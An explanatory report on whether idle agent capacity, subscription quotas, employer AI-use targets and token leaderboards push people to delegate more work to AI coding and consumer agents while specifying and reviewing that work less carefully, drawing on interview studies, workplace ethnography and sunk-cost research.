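# Pressure to delegate more and how carefully people supervise AI agents

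## What does supervising an AI agent involve, and what is the claim about idle agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little or no human input along the way. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent with a programming task reads the existing files, changes some of them, runs the program and tries again if something breaks. This can take seconds or hours. Supervising an agent means telling it what you want, monitoring its work to some degree and deciding whether to accept the result.

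Some programmers already normally work this way. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said in a March 2026 interview that around December he went from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it, as Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*.

While an agent works, its user can start another. Parallel agents work at the same time on separate tasks for one person. Idle capacity is agent time that the person could use at little or no extra cost but doesn't. The worry is that idle capacity feels like waste to some people, who then start more tasks than they can properly describe or check.

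### One task, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to add a limit on failed log-in attempts to a company's website. She starts with a specification, in which she tells the agent the goal, the constraints, the context and how she will judge success. "Lock accounts after too many wrong passwords" is a poor specification because it leaves open how many is too many, whether the lock ends by itself, and whether an attacker can lock a customer out on purpose. The agent's code will contain some answer to each of these questions, and she will have to check the work to find any answer she didn't supply.

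Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they do at this stage and the later ones. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and most used agents every day. The findings are therefore skilled, heavy users' descriptions of their own habits, with agents that are now more than a year old. The researchers did not time reviews or count the errors that developers missed.

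The paper groups the oversight that participants described into four forms. Two come before the agent starts (a priori control and co-planning), one while it runs (real-time monitoring) and one after it has finished (post hoc review). A priori control means settings and standing instructions, for instance a file that explains how the project's code fits together, or a list of things the agent must never delete. Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent before it starts, cutting the job into small pieces, and sometimes writing the few crucial lines by hand. Some participants put a lot of time into this preparation and others left the default settings alone. Getting the level of detail right is hard even for people who try. In one participant's example, an agent asked for a trip from X to Y with a break at T may write code for exactly those three places, when the request called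 for a new setting for the length of the break.

Once the agent is running, many coding tools pause before it executes a command or edits a file and wait for the user's permission. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Turning it on can be reckless or perfectly sensible, depending on what else limits the damage. The software engineer Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, describes running agents on his own machine with no approvals when he is confident that malicious instructions can't reach them. He sends riskier jobs to a remote service, where the worst outcome is a leak of his source code. (He adds that he ought to isolate the local agents better.)

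Our developer can also monitor the agent in real time, reading its log of actions or its stated reasoning and stopping it if it goes wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants rarely did this, and that those who did mostly glanced. The researchers suspect this is because participants working on production software usually delegated small jobs that an agent could finish in about a minute. When people did catch a problem mid-run, it was often just because the agent was taking unusually long. One participant had given up on redirecting an agent that had gone wrong, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

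The next step is review, the examination of finished work before anyone accepts it. The developer reads the changed lines, runs the tests and tries to lock herself out of a test account. If she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. A colleague or a program normally reviews the proposal too, and then someone merges it, which adds the change to the shared code. Gergely, in *New trend*, describes this as the ordinary path, except that changes needing no review are merged directly. One piece of agent work may therefore go through two human reviews, by the person who delegated it and by a colleague. Project records capture the colleague's review much better, because the developer's own reading before she opens the pull request often leaves no trace.

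Review was what the interviewees talked about most, and they found it laborious. They were reading code they hadn't written, in large volumes, and each correction meant reading it again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that people use to cope:

- They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, and check the plan instead of the code.
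- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One participant argued that with good enough tests, which humans would have to vouch for, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skim summaries, file lists and function names for anything that looks out of place.
- They trust the agent where they don't know enough to judge it. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

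The paper describes these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right for the tests at least, since a good test can catch things that a tired reader misses. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas looks worse, because people then check less carefully where they are least able to notice a mistake. The paper also reports signs of automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine, in these cases.

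How much people checked also depended on the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. These shortcuts appeared among people who mostly delegated small, quick tasks and cared little about the cost of running agents, so developers evidently cut corners in review even without pressure to keep idle agents busy.

### Three agents at once

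The same developer may not be able to keep three agents busy. In an invented example, each task takes her 5 minutes to specify and 10 to review, and the agent runs for 20 minutes in between. With one agent, a full cycle lasts 35 minutes, and she has nothing to do for 20 of them. With two agents, she works 30 minutes in every 35. With three, each round takes 45 minutes of her time, so every agent spends 10 minutes per round waiting for her. Her fan-out, the largest number of agents she can serve without leaving any waiting, is two.

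She can accept the wait. If she wants to keep all three agents busy, she has to cut her own time per task from 15 minutes to 10. She could spend 5 minutes less on the specification or the review, or find a real saving, such as tests that do part of the checking for her. The claim about idle agents is about which of these options people choose.

The arithmetic also leaves out what a person loses by switching between tasks. *Your parallel Agent limit* argues that a person has to keep a separate sense of how far to trust each agent, and that this sense decays while they look elsewhere. The essay *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) argues more broadly that starting an agent takes a sentence, but one person still has to judge its work. On this account, overloaded reviewers review shallowly, or accept code because they no longer have the attention to form an opinion.

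Practitioners who have tried parallel agents mostly agree that review is the bottleneck, and several have responded by limiting what they delegate. Willison still reviews only one significant change at a time, and gives his other agents research questions and minor maintenance. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he starts parallel agents less often than he used to because he can only review so much. A scientist writing in *The human experience of coding with an agent* (2025) tried running many agents and ended the day frazzled, with a lot of bad code. These anecdotes come from people reflective enough to write about their habits, so they are weak evidence of how common restraint is, but they do show that people who can run many agents don't always become careless about delegating.

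### The claim, link by link

The claim has three parts: idle capacity leads people to start more tasks, having more tasks leads them to write vaguer specifications, and having more tasks leads them to review less. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

The feeling behind the first link does exist. *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale* describes a programmer abandoning a half-read change to restart an agent that has just finished, because "an idle agent is money on fire". If the feeling changes behaviour, people should start more tasks when unused capacity is visible or about to expire, even if the amount of useful work waiting stays the same. It would count against the link if the number of tasks followed the backlog, and people left agents idle whenever they had nothing worthwhile to delegate or no time to check the work. Rising use is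 weak evidence for the link, because people would be expected to use a tool more as it gets cheaper and better, even if they felt no pressure.

Comparing the same person's instructions for similar tasks on busy and quiet days can help show whether pressure to delegate makes specifications less careful. This link is more likely if the person leaves out goals, limits or success criteria when running more agents, and then has to send more corrections. Instructions that stay complete, or become fuller because the person knows they won't be watching, are evidence against it. Word counts are a poor measure of completeness because a short prompt may rely on a long file of standing instructions, and a long prompt can still omit something essential.

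Less review could mean less time spent on each change, lower review coverage (the share of pull requests that receive at least one review), or more silent approvals, where a human approves without commenting. Any of these would support the third link if it occurred as one person ran more tasks at once, for changes of similar size and risk. The link would fail if reviewers kept their usual pace and let finished work pile up, or cut the number of agents as Ronacher did.

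How carefully someone specifies a task also affects how hard the result is to review. Willison finds code much easier to review when it follows his own detailed specification, because he doesn't first have to work out what it is for. A busy person who writes a vague specification therefore makes review harder just when they have less time for it, though a shorter review can be justified if the specification was careful.

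### The rival explanation

The main rival explanation is that people may check less because agents have become more reliable. Spending ten minutes checking a kind of change that almost never goes wrong is a bad use of time.

Usage records alone can rarely show whether people check agents less because the agents are more reliable or because they feel pressure to delegate more. Better models and easier parallel work arrived together, and either could explain more tasks, fewer interruptions and quicker approvals. A log showing that someone approved a change after twelve seconds doesn't show whether they had good grounds for trusting it or had another agent waiting. The mix of tasks also shifts. If agents encourage people to build more throwaway prototypes, average checking falls even though nobody has become less careful with anything important. Care can also move to an earlier stage. *The Work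 Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), whose seven-stage framework includes waiting as a separate stage, found that developers credited stronger plans with letting them watch less.

A more telling study would compare how carefully one person checks the same model's work, on the same kind of task, on a quiet afternoon and a busy one. If the person checks less on the busy afternoon, pressure would explain the difference, but the agent's reliability alone would not. Researchers could also plant errors in agents' work and see whether people catch fewer of them as they run more agents.

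Both explanations can be true, and better agents don't necessarily make it safe to check less. If an agent's error rate halves from 10% to 5% while its user goes from delegating 10 tasks a week to 30, the number of faulty results rises from 1 a week to 1.5. The reliability explanation also depends on people knowing how reliable their agents are, and someone who has stopped looking closely has less chance to find out.

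### Purchases and email

Most of the evidence on this comes from software, where pull requests, comments and test results leave a record. Consumer agents now raise the same question but leave much less of a record. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, it drafts and sends email and looks for deals once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps prevent actions the user hasn't approved. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people had used it by late October. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete, so it has a direct interest in how much shopping people delegate.

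OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, later that September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel, budgeting and programming among their uses. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents", and they can find work for themselves. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now cheaper, then starts a refund request once the user approves. With an agent like that, the number of tasks can grow even if the user doesn't think of new ones.

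For now, Meta and OpenAI both have a person approve each purchase. Muse can keep comparing products after the shopper closes the app, but it needs separate approval for each purchase even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The check confirms who is approving, but a hurried shopper can pass it without reading the order. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

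Parallel agents are coming to consumers too. Downes (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, its Muse competitor*, quotes a report that OpenAI plans to let people add more dots and increase each one's output by raising either its speed or the total work it can take on each month. A person can leave a monthly allowance of work unused.

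## Why does an idle agent feel like waste, and do people start more tasks because of it?

Leaving an agent idle is sometimes a real loss and sometimes only feels like one. The feeling has four plausible sources: useful work the agent could have done, quota that expires at the end of the week, reluctance to waste money already spent, and dislike of having nothing to do. Starting a task because it is worth doing is a good use of time, but starting one only because the subscription is already paid for probably isn't.

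### Useful work left undone

Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing you could have done with a resource but didn't. If a developer has a bug to fix, an agent that could fix it and enough time to check the result, then leaving the agent idle all afternoon means giving up a bug fix. She should start the task, and we don't need psychology to explain why she does.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) ends with an example of someone who reasoned correctly about sunk costs. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity because he couldn't sell enough lamps. He worked out that making 25% more would add only 2% to his costs, since he had to pay most of them anyway. He then sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of a lamp but well above the added cost of making them.

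The case for filling an idle agent has the same form, and it depends on the extra cost being small. The developer in the earlier invented example spent 15 minutes on each task. If her time is worth $60 an hour, each task uses $15 of it, even if the agent is free, so a task worth less than that is better left undone. When she ran three agents, she was already working without a break, so she lost nothing during the 10 minutes each agent spent waiting for her in every round. Turning those minutes into finished work would have taken more of her time.

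An idle agent is a loss only if there is a worthwhile task for it and a person free to supervise it. Someone who ignores the time they would spend supervising will see any idle time as a loss.

### What one more task costs under current plans

Prices affect how easy that mistake is to make. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, mainly through flat monthly subscriptions with quotas. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that both have had a 5-hour quota and a weekly one. The 5-hour quota spreads the load on the companies' servers. The weekly quota stops a subscriber from using a month's worth of work in one day and cancelling. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, reports that Claude Code's 5-hour window opens with the user's first message and its weekly quota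 resets every seven days at a fixed time.

Anthropic doubled the 5-hour quota in May 2026, Vonk reports. A week later it raised the weekly limit by 50%, which Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes as a temporary offer. After several extensions, the company announced a permanent 25% increase from 14 September, according to Saini (2026) in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. A larger quota helps people who keep running out, but those who don't reach the limit just have more left over each week.

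GitHub went the other way with Copilot, its coding assistant. Copilot plans used to include an allowance of "premium requests", and GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. Since 1 June 2026 most users have instead spent credits according to how much text the model reads and writes. Each plan includes monthly credits, which by late August were worth $70 on the $39 plan and $200 on the $100 plan, according to ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot*. Microsoft planned a similar change for new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business licences bought through resellers, which were due to have usage-based billing on by default from 1 December, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (October 2026).

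This kind of metering still leaves some prepaid capacity. A Copilot subscriber who has credits left this month can start another task without adding to the bill. GitHub also lets a company pool its employees' credits, so that colleagues can use what one worker doesn't. GitHub says this "helps eliminate stranded capacity".

On a flat plan, the next task is free only some of the time. If a subscriber is going to hit the weekly limit on Friday, running a trivial task on Monday means giving up a better one later. The table shows what a person loses by leaving an agent idle under each arrangement. In every row, the person also spends time specifying tasks and reviewing the results.

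| Plan and situation | Price of one more task | What an idle agent costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly quota that the user won't use up (Claude Code, Codex) | Nothing | Whatever the user could have done with the quota before it reset |
| Weekly quota that the user will use up | A different task later in the week | Nothing, unless the delay matters |
| Monthly credits in a company pool (Copilot Business) | Nothing until the pool runs out, then the published rate | Nothing, if a colleague uses the credits |
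| Payment for all use (Anthropic's consumption-based Enterprise seats) | The metered price | Only the value of the task, and the user saves the price |

If expiring quota makes people feel wasteful, the feeling should be strongest in the top row. User complaints are loosely consistent with this. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) looked at forum discussions from late September onwards and found that talk of quitting was loudest where people spend a dollar allowance at metered rates on expensive models. One person on a $200-a-month plan for Cursor, a coding tool, wrote that one small task used about 21% of the monthly quota. These users worry about running out, so an idle agent is presumably a relief. This is weak evidence, though, because people with plenty of allowance left have little reason to complain.

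Metering also discourages only the people who see the bill. An employee whose company pays may treat a metered agent as free unless the company sets a budget for each user, which GitHub now allows.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that you can't recover. It shouldn't affect what you decide to do next, but Arkes and Blumer argue that people are often more inclined to continue with something once they have invested in it. They think this is because people don't want to appear wasteful.

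Their most realistic test used season tickets, which are much like a subscription. The first 60 people to buy one for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season paid the normal $15 or got a discount of $2 or $7, in an order randomised beforehand. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples, leaving groups of 18, 19 and 17, and counted colour-coded ticket stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with $2 off and 3.29 for those with $7 off. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

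These people were spending real money and choosing how to spend real evenings, which is a strength of the study, but the evidence for an effect of price is weak. Price had no significant effect in the overall statistical test. The reported effect comes from planned comparisons using one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. If people went to plays to avoid wasting their money, those who got the larger discount and paid $8 should also have gone less often than those who paid $13, but the two groups went about equally often. Perhaps getting any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing.

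The paper's questionnaires isolate the dislike of waste better, though with imaginary money. In one, students imagined buying a frozen dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5, and having to throw one away. Of the 89 who answered, 66 correctly had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 one. In another, about a third of students chose the more expensive of two prepaid ski trips even though they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Teaching people about sunk costs didn't seem to help, since the share was much the same among economics students who had just covered the topic in class.

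Like the theatregoers, people who subscribe to an agent service pay in advance, and each further use takes only time. There are reasons to expect a stronger effect with agents. The theatre effect faded after the first half of the season, but subscribers pay again every month, which could renew it. Going to another play also takes up an evening straight away, whereas starting another agent takes a sentence and the work of checking comes later, so someone deciding whether to use up their quota may not think about it.

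Many people, though, use agents that their employer pays for. Arkes and Blumer expected waste to bother people less when the money wasn't theirs, and got mixed results. They asked students whether to spend the last of a research budget finishing a plane when a competitor was already selling a better one. Of the students asked to imagine being the company's president, 41 of 48 said yes, compared with 37 of 58 when the question described someone else's company. In another question, students chose between two ski trips. Those who imagined winning one free trip were about as likely to pick the more expensive destination as those who imagined having paid for both trips. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion, so it is unclear whether an idle agent would bother someone less on a company plan.

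The sunk-cost effect also doesn't explain every case of using up a quota before it expires. If a task is worth the time it takes to supervise, a subscriber with quota left should start it, whatever the subscription cost. The fee distorts the decision only when it leads the subscriber to start a task that isn't worth that time.

### A reason to be busy

The other psychological explanation, which doesn't involve money, is idleness aversion. Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness*, argue that people dread being idle but won't keep busy without a reason, though even a poor reason is enough.

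Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) describes an experiment that tested this. College students (nearly a hundred, according to Big Think) filled in a survey and then had 15 minutes until the next one. They could hand in the first survey just outside the room and wait, or take it to a place that was a 12- to 15-minute round trip away. They got candy at either place. When the candy was the same at both, 32% of students took the walk. When one place had milk chocolate and the other had dark, about 59% did, because the difference gave them an excuse to go. A general preference for milk chocolate can't explain the increase, since the researchers swapped which chocolate was further away for half the students.

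Students who walked said they had felt happier during the break than those who waited. Cheerful people might just be more likely to walk, so in a second experiment the researchers told students where to go. Those sent on the long walk again reported being happier.

A developer waiting 20 minutes for an agent is in a similar position to these students, and a task from her to-do list is a much better excuse to stay busy than chocolate was for them. I expect this is a large part of why people start a second agent while the first is running.

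The students' situation differs from the developer's in a few ways. The students had put their things away and had nothing else to do, while the developer can answer email, review earlier work or take a break. Walking filled time the students had no other use for, but a second agent gets another 15 minutes of work done for the developer. The students were also idle themselves, so the experiments don't show why someone who is already busy would be bothered by an idle machine. That person is more likely to be bothered by the money or output being lost.

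### Waiting as the trigger

The most direct evidence on when people start parallel agents comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research, half of them PhD interns, before building and testing a tool for supervising several agents. They recruited through an internal mailing list, asking for people with extensive experience of running more than two AI coding sessions at once. Each interview lasted an hour and included a walk through a real project, usually with the participant sharing their screen.

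Participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time running several AI sessions in parallel, 48.6% running a single session and 6.1% working without AI. The most common arrangement was three sessions at once, reported by 8 of the 14 participants. The maximum each participant had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who described delegating small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

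Participants consistently said that they started parallel sessions while waiting for an agent to finish. One said "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen". Another compared the wait to waiting for code to compile, which used to give programmers an excuse to do nothing. This person was almost always answering an agent's question or redirecting an agent when running five or six sessions, and said it felt like coding full time again. A third wanted to scale up to several sessions, "trying to keep them and myself busy".

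That last remark combines the two kinds of idleness, and it came from the participant who worried about "wasting my agent's time". Participants kept discovering that an agent had stopped to ask a question and nobody had noticed, which delayed a task the person wanted done. In that context, the worry isn't evidence that people invent tasks to keep agents occupied, though it sounds like guilt about unused capacity.

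These interviews also contain evidence that waiting doesn't make people careless. Long and colleagues report that before participants filled spare time with more sessions, they broke the work into pieces, decided which task needed the closest attention, and gave the agents relevant files, constraints and success criteria. Nine had made reusable instructions or similar materials. Several also limited the number of sessions or the overlap between them. One had run agents on overlapping parts of a project and spent "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

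All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort, but they carried on, presumably because they thought it was worth it. However, they were describing their own practice to colleagues who were studying how to do it well, so they may have mainly recalled the days when they were more careful.

### More work without being asked

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a wider range of workers at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they were on site two days a week and interviewed people in engineering, product, design and operations. Ye told Counts, of Berkeley's business school, that she sat in on meetings, watched people work and did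 more than 40 interviews, in which she asked people to describe their workflows and what had changed since they began using AI. She also said they hadn't started with a hypothesis about whether AI increases work.

They concluded that AI had intensified work in three ways:

- **People took on a wider range of tasks.** Product managers and designers began writing code, for example, and researchers took on engineering work.
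- **Work spread into breaks.** People sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Some sent a last quick one before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away.
- **People did more things at once.** They left AI running in the background while they wrote documents or sat in meetings, and some ran several agents.

The last prompt before leaving is the clearest sign here of people trying to avoid idle capacity, because someone about to stop working can't be sending it out of boredom. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the article adds that people were "reviving long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background, and that the number of open tasks kept growing. This suggests that people added tasks they would otherwise have left alone. It's unclear how many were worth doing, since some had presumably been deferred because they weren't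 very important, and others because nobody had been able to do them.

Most of the extra work seems to have been voluntary. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, and the researchers say employees often did more without being asked. By their account, people did more because AI made more possible and many found it rewarding, which is a different motive from guilt. A designer who can suddenly build a working prototype has a good reason to build one even if she has never thought about an agent being idle.

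However, some people got extra work because their colleagues chose to delegate more. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* reports that engineers ended up reviewing and correcting code that their colleagues had produced with AI. Ye also told Counts that voluntary effort can become the standard everyone has to meet. If so, workers at such a company could be under pressure even if no manager told them to do more.

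### Inventing work to use up a quota

Neither study describes anyone starting a task because quota was about to expire. The only evidence of this comes from personal accounts, and Woolf's is unusually explicit. Woolf, a data scientist who was paying $100 a month for Codex, tries to use as much of his weekly quota as he can because he dislikes wasting money. He kept a browser window open to monitor his usage and set phone reminders for when each quota reset.

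In July 2026 OpenAI reset everyone's weekly quota six times in about two weeks, without warning. Woolf acknowledges that the resets were free, but they usually came when he had at least half of his quota left, and he felt he had "wasted" $12 each time. He urgently thought up new projects to use the quota before the next reset. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, $12 is worth 12 minutes, less than it would take to specify and review a single task.

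Woolf also says that he might just be burnt out and need a break, and that frequent resets would give him a reason to go back to the $20 plan. Going back would be a sensible response to having too much capacity. Vonk reacted more mildly to his quota, by scheduling his heaviest agent work for just after the weekly reset. This affects when he delegates, but there is no sign that he delegates more.

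### What this shows about cause

The interviews are good evidence that waiting affects when people start tasks. Participants brought up waiting as their reason, which fits the psychology, and they had no obvious motive to make it up. But the interviews don't show that waiting increases the total number of tasks. Someone who starts three tasks at ten o'clock might have finished the same three by the end of the day anyway. Long and colleagues also chose people who already ran parallel agents, so they couldn't find out how many developers try working that way and stop, or are happy to leave agents idle. The 45% figure is an average of 14 people's estimates of their own time.

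The ethnography is better evidence that the total goes up, because the researchers watched a workplace for months and people there were taking on work they would previously have left to others or not attempted. But the study covered one company, had no similar group working without AI, and relies heavily on people's memories of how they worked before. The published findings also don't count tasks. Most importantly, idle capacity was only one of the changes. People could do more kinds of work, they enjoyed it, and expectations may have risen. Any of these would lead to more tasks even if nobody minded leaving an agent idle.

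Woolf's account is the only one here in which expiring capacity clearly led to extra tasks, and he is one enthusiast describing an unusual two weeks. I suspect that dislike of waiting is common and mainly changes when people start tasks, while guilt about unused quota is rarer and more likely to make them start tasks that aren't worth doing.

The companies that sell these agents could test whether expiring quotas lead people to start more tasks. On Codex, a subscriber's new week begins with their first prompt after a reset, so quotas expire at different times for different people, and the timing has little to do with how much work they have waiting. If people with plenty of quota left started more tasks just before it expired, that would show that expiry affects behaviour. Some of those extra tasks could be sensible, since people may save quota in case something important comes up and then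 use the rest on minor jobs. But if they also abandoned those last tasks unusually often, or never opened the results, it would be much harder to argue that the work had been worth starting.

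## How do employers' targets and usage rankings add to the pressure?

An employee who doesn't mind leaving an agent idle may still start extra tasks because her employer wants her to use AI more. Some employers tell staff that they expect this. Others set output targets, or rank and appraise people by how many tokens they use. (AI companies bill by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long.) Each approach rewards different behaviour, but none directly rewards checking an agent's work.

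### Telling staff to use AI

Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, set an early and widely copied example. In a memo dated 20 March 2025, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Teams that wanted more people or resources first had to show that AI couldn't do the job, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*. The company also added questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

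Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was stricter. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave engineers until the end of the week to set up two AI coding assistants. He called those who hadn't to a meeting on Saturday and fired the ones who had no good reason for not doing so. He also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of that quarter, up from about a third. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* that Armstrong told staff they didn't have to use the tools every day until they'd had some training.

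An expectation like Shopify's rewards people for trying AI and for being seen to use it. Someone who runs one agent and reads every line it writes can easily meet that expectation. Armstrong's goal for the share of AI-written code gives engineers more reason to accept an agent's bad code, because throwing it out and writing their own presumably lowers the share.

### Asking for more output

An output target rewards finished work, such as merged pull requests. At 15 minutes of her time per task, the developer in the earlier example could finish four tasks an hour with enough agents. If she halves her 10-minute reviews, she can finish six, raising her measured output by 50%. Careful review helps her meet the target only if the errors it catches would otherwise have taken up her time later, when a test, a colleague or a failure exposed them. Reviewing a colleague's pull request doesn't add to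 her own count. An output target also doesn't measure the effort of reviewing and correcting AI output, which *At What Cost?* (2026) calls "invisible oversight labor".

Some employers set a numerical target. One software company, for example, asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests. Often the target is just a manager's assumption that people with AI should be faster. A developer surveyed in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available". In *用了AI，大厂牛马更累更卷了* (2026), an article about how AI has made work at large Chinese technology companies more tiring and competitive, 桃晏昭 writes that managers there ask why delivery is still slow when everyone has AI. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that staff at AI companies told the BBC much the same,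 although the race to release new models also explains their long hours.

Higher expectations don't necessarily overwhelm people. In *The Fast and Spurious*, 68.6% of frequent AI users agreed that their workload was manageable, compared with 55.3% of less frequent users. AI may have lightened the frequent users' work, or people with manageable workloads may have had more time to learn the tools.

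### Ranking people by tokens

The clearest reports of people inventing work for agents come from token rankings. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which compared the token use of more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens over 30 days, and that some people left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. The top user's tokens alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The leaderboard came down in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. Meta said the employee had decided to remove it without being asked.

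The leaderboard was unofficial, but when it appeared, Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. According to *The Pulse*, engineers at Meta told Gergely that people near the top were producing throwaway work, which anyone could see by reading their prompts. One engineer also had the impression that careless AI-generated code had caused some outages.

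A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about wasting tokens to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that would never ship, and gave it jobs that were faster to do by hand. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed for slightly above average.

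Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards in 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the *Financial Times* that colleagues were running agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon had said that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several employees thought managers were watching it anyway. One employee told the technology site 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, that complaint came in a performance review, so the employees who thought managers were watching may have been right.

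Some Chinese companies have linked token use to careers more openly. In April 2026 an Alibaba department publicly praised an algorithm engineer for using the most tokens that month, and a manager said the ranking would be one reference point for appraisals and promotions, according to a report by the business outlet 36Kr that 桃晏昭 cites. 凤凰网's *AI戳破了打工人“减负”幻想，反倒催生职场内卷* (2026) describes usage rankings at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. In the same article, an employee at an unnamed large company said some colleagues had agents build games like Snake just to use up tokens.

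Nearly all these accounts come from anonymous employees, so we can't tell from them what share of token use was pointless. But people at several companies independently described the same tricks, and some admitted using them. The rankings therefore almost certainly led people to start worthless tasks.

### Why token counts stop measuring well

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone ranks staff by tokens, someone who uses many has probably found many uses for AI, because people mostly run agents when they have a task in mind. Once the count affects their reputation or promotion, they have a reason to raise it without a useful task. A manager can then no longer use a high count to tell an inventive engineer from one who left an agent running on needless work.

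Token counts would be a poor measure of good work even if nobody cheated. Suppose two developers ask an agent to fix the same bug. One writes a precise specification, and the agent succeeds on its first attempt, using 200,000 tokens. The other writes a vague one, and the agent needs three attempts and 600,000 tokens. The second developer scores three times as high for the same fix. If the first developer spends half an hour reading the change herself, her score stays the same.

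Pointless tasks are wasteful, but they do little direct harm to checking because output that won't be used, such as a throwaway game, doesn't need review. They matter more if they take up time that people would have spent on real work. An output target seems more dangerous for supervision because it pushes people to ship work that others will rely on. Rankings also become more dangerous when people try to climb them with real code, as one engineer suspected was happening at Meta.

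Shopify's experience suggests that an employer can track tokens without encouraging so much waste. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company had renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When someone's spending spikes, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm the spike was deliberate. Thawar also asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, which would make it embarrassing to have nothing to show. These conversations are more a check on whether the work is useful than on whether anyone reviewed it.

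### From rankings to budgets

By the summer of 2026, several of these companies were trying to limit the AI use they had encouraged. Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon's official reason for the closure was that the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use the tools, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

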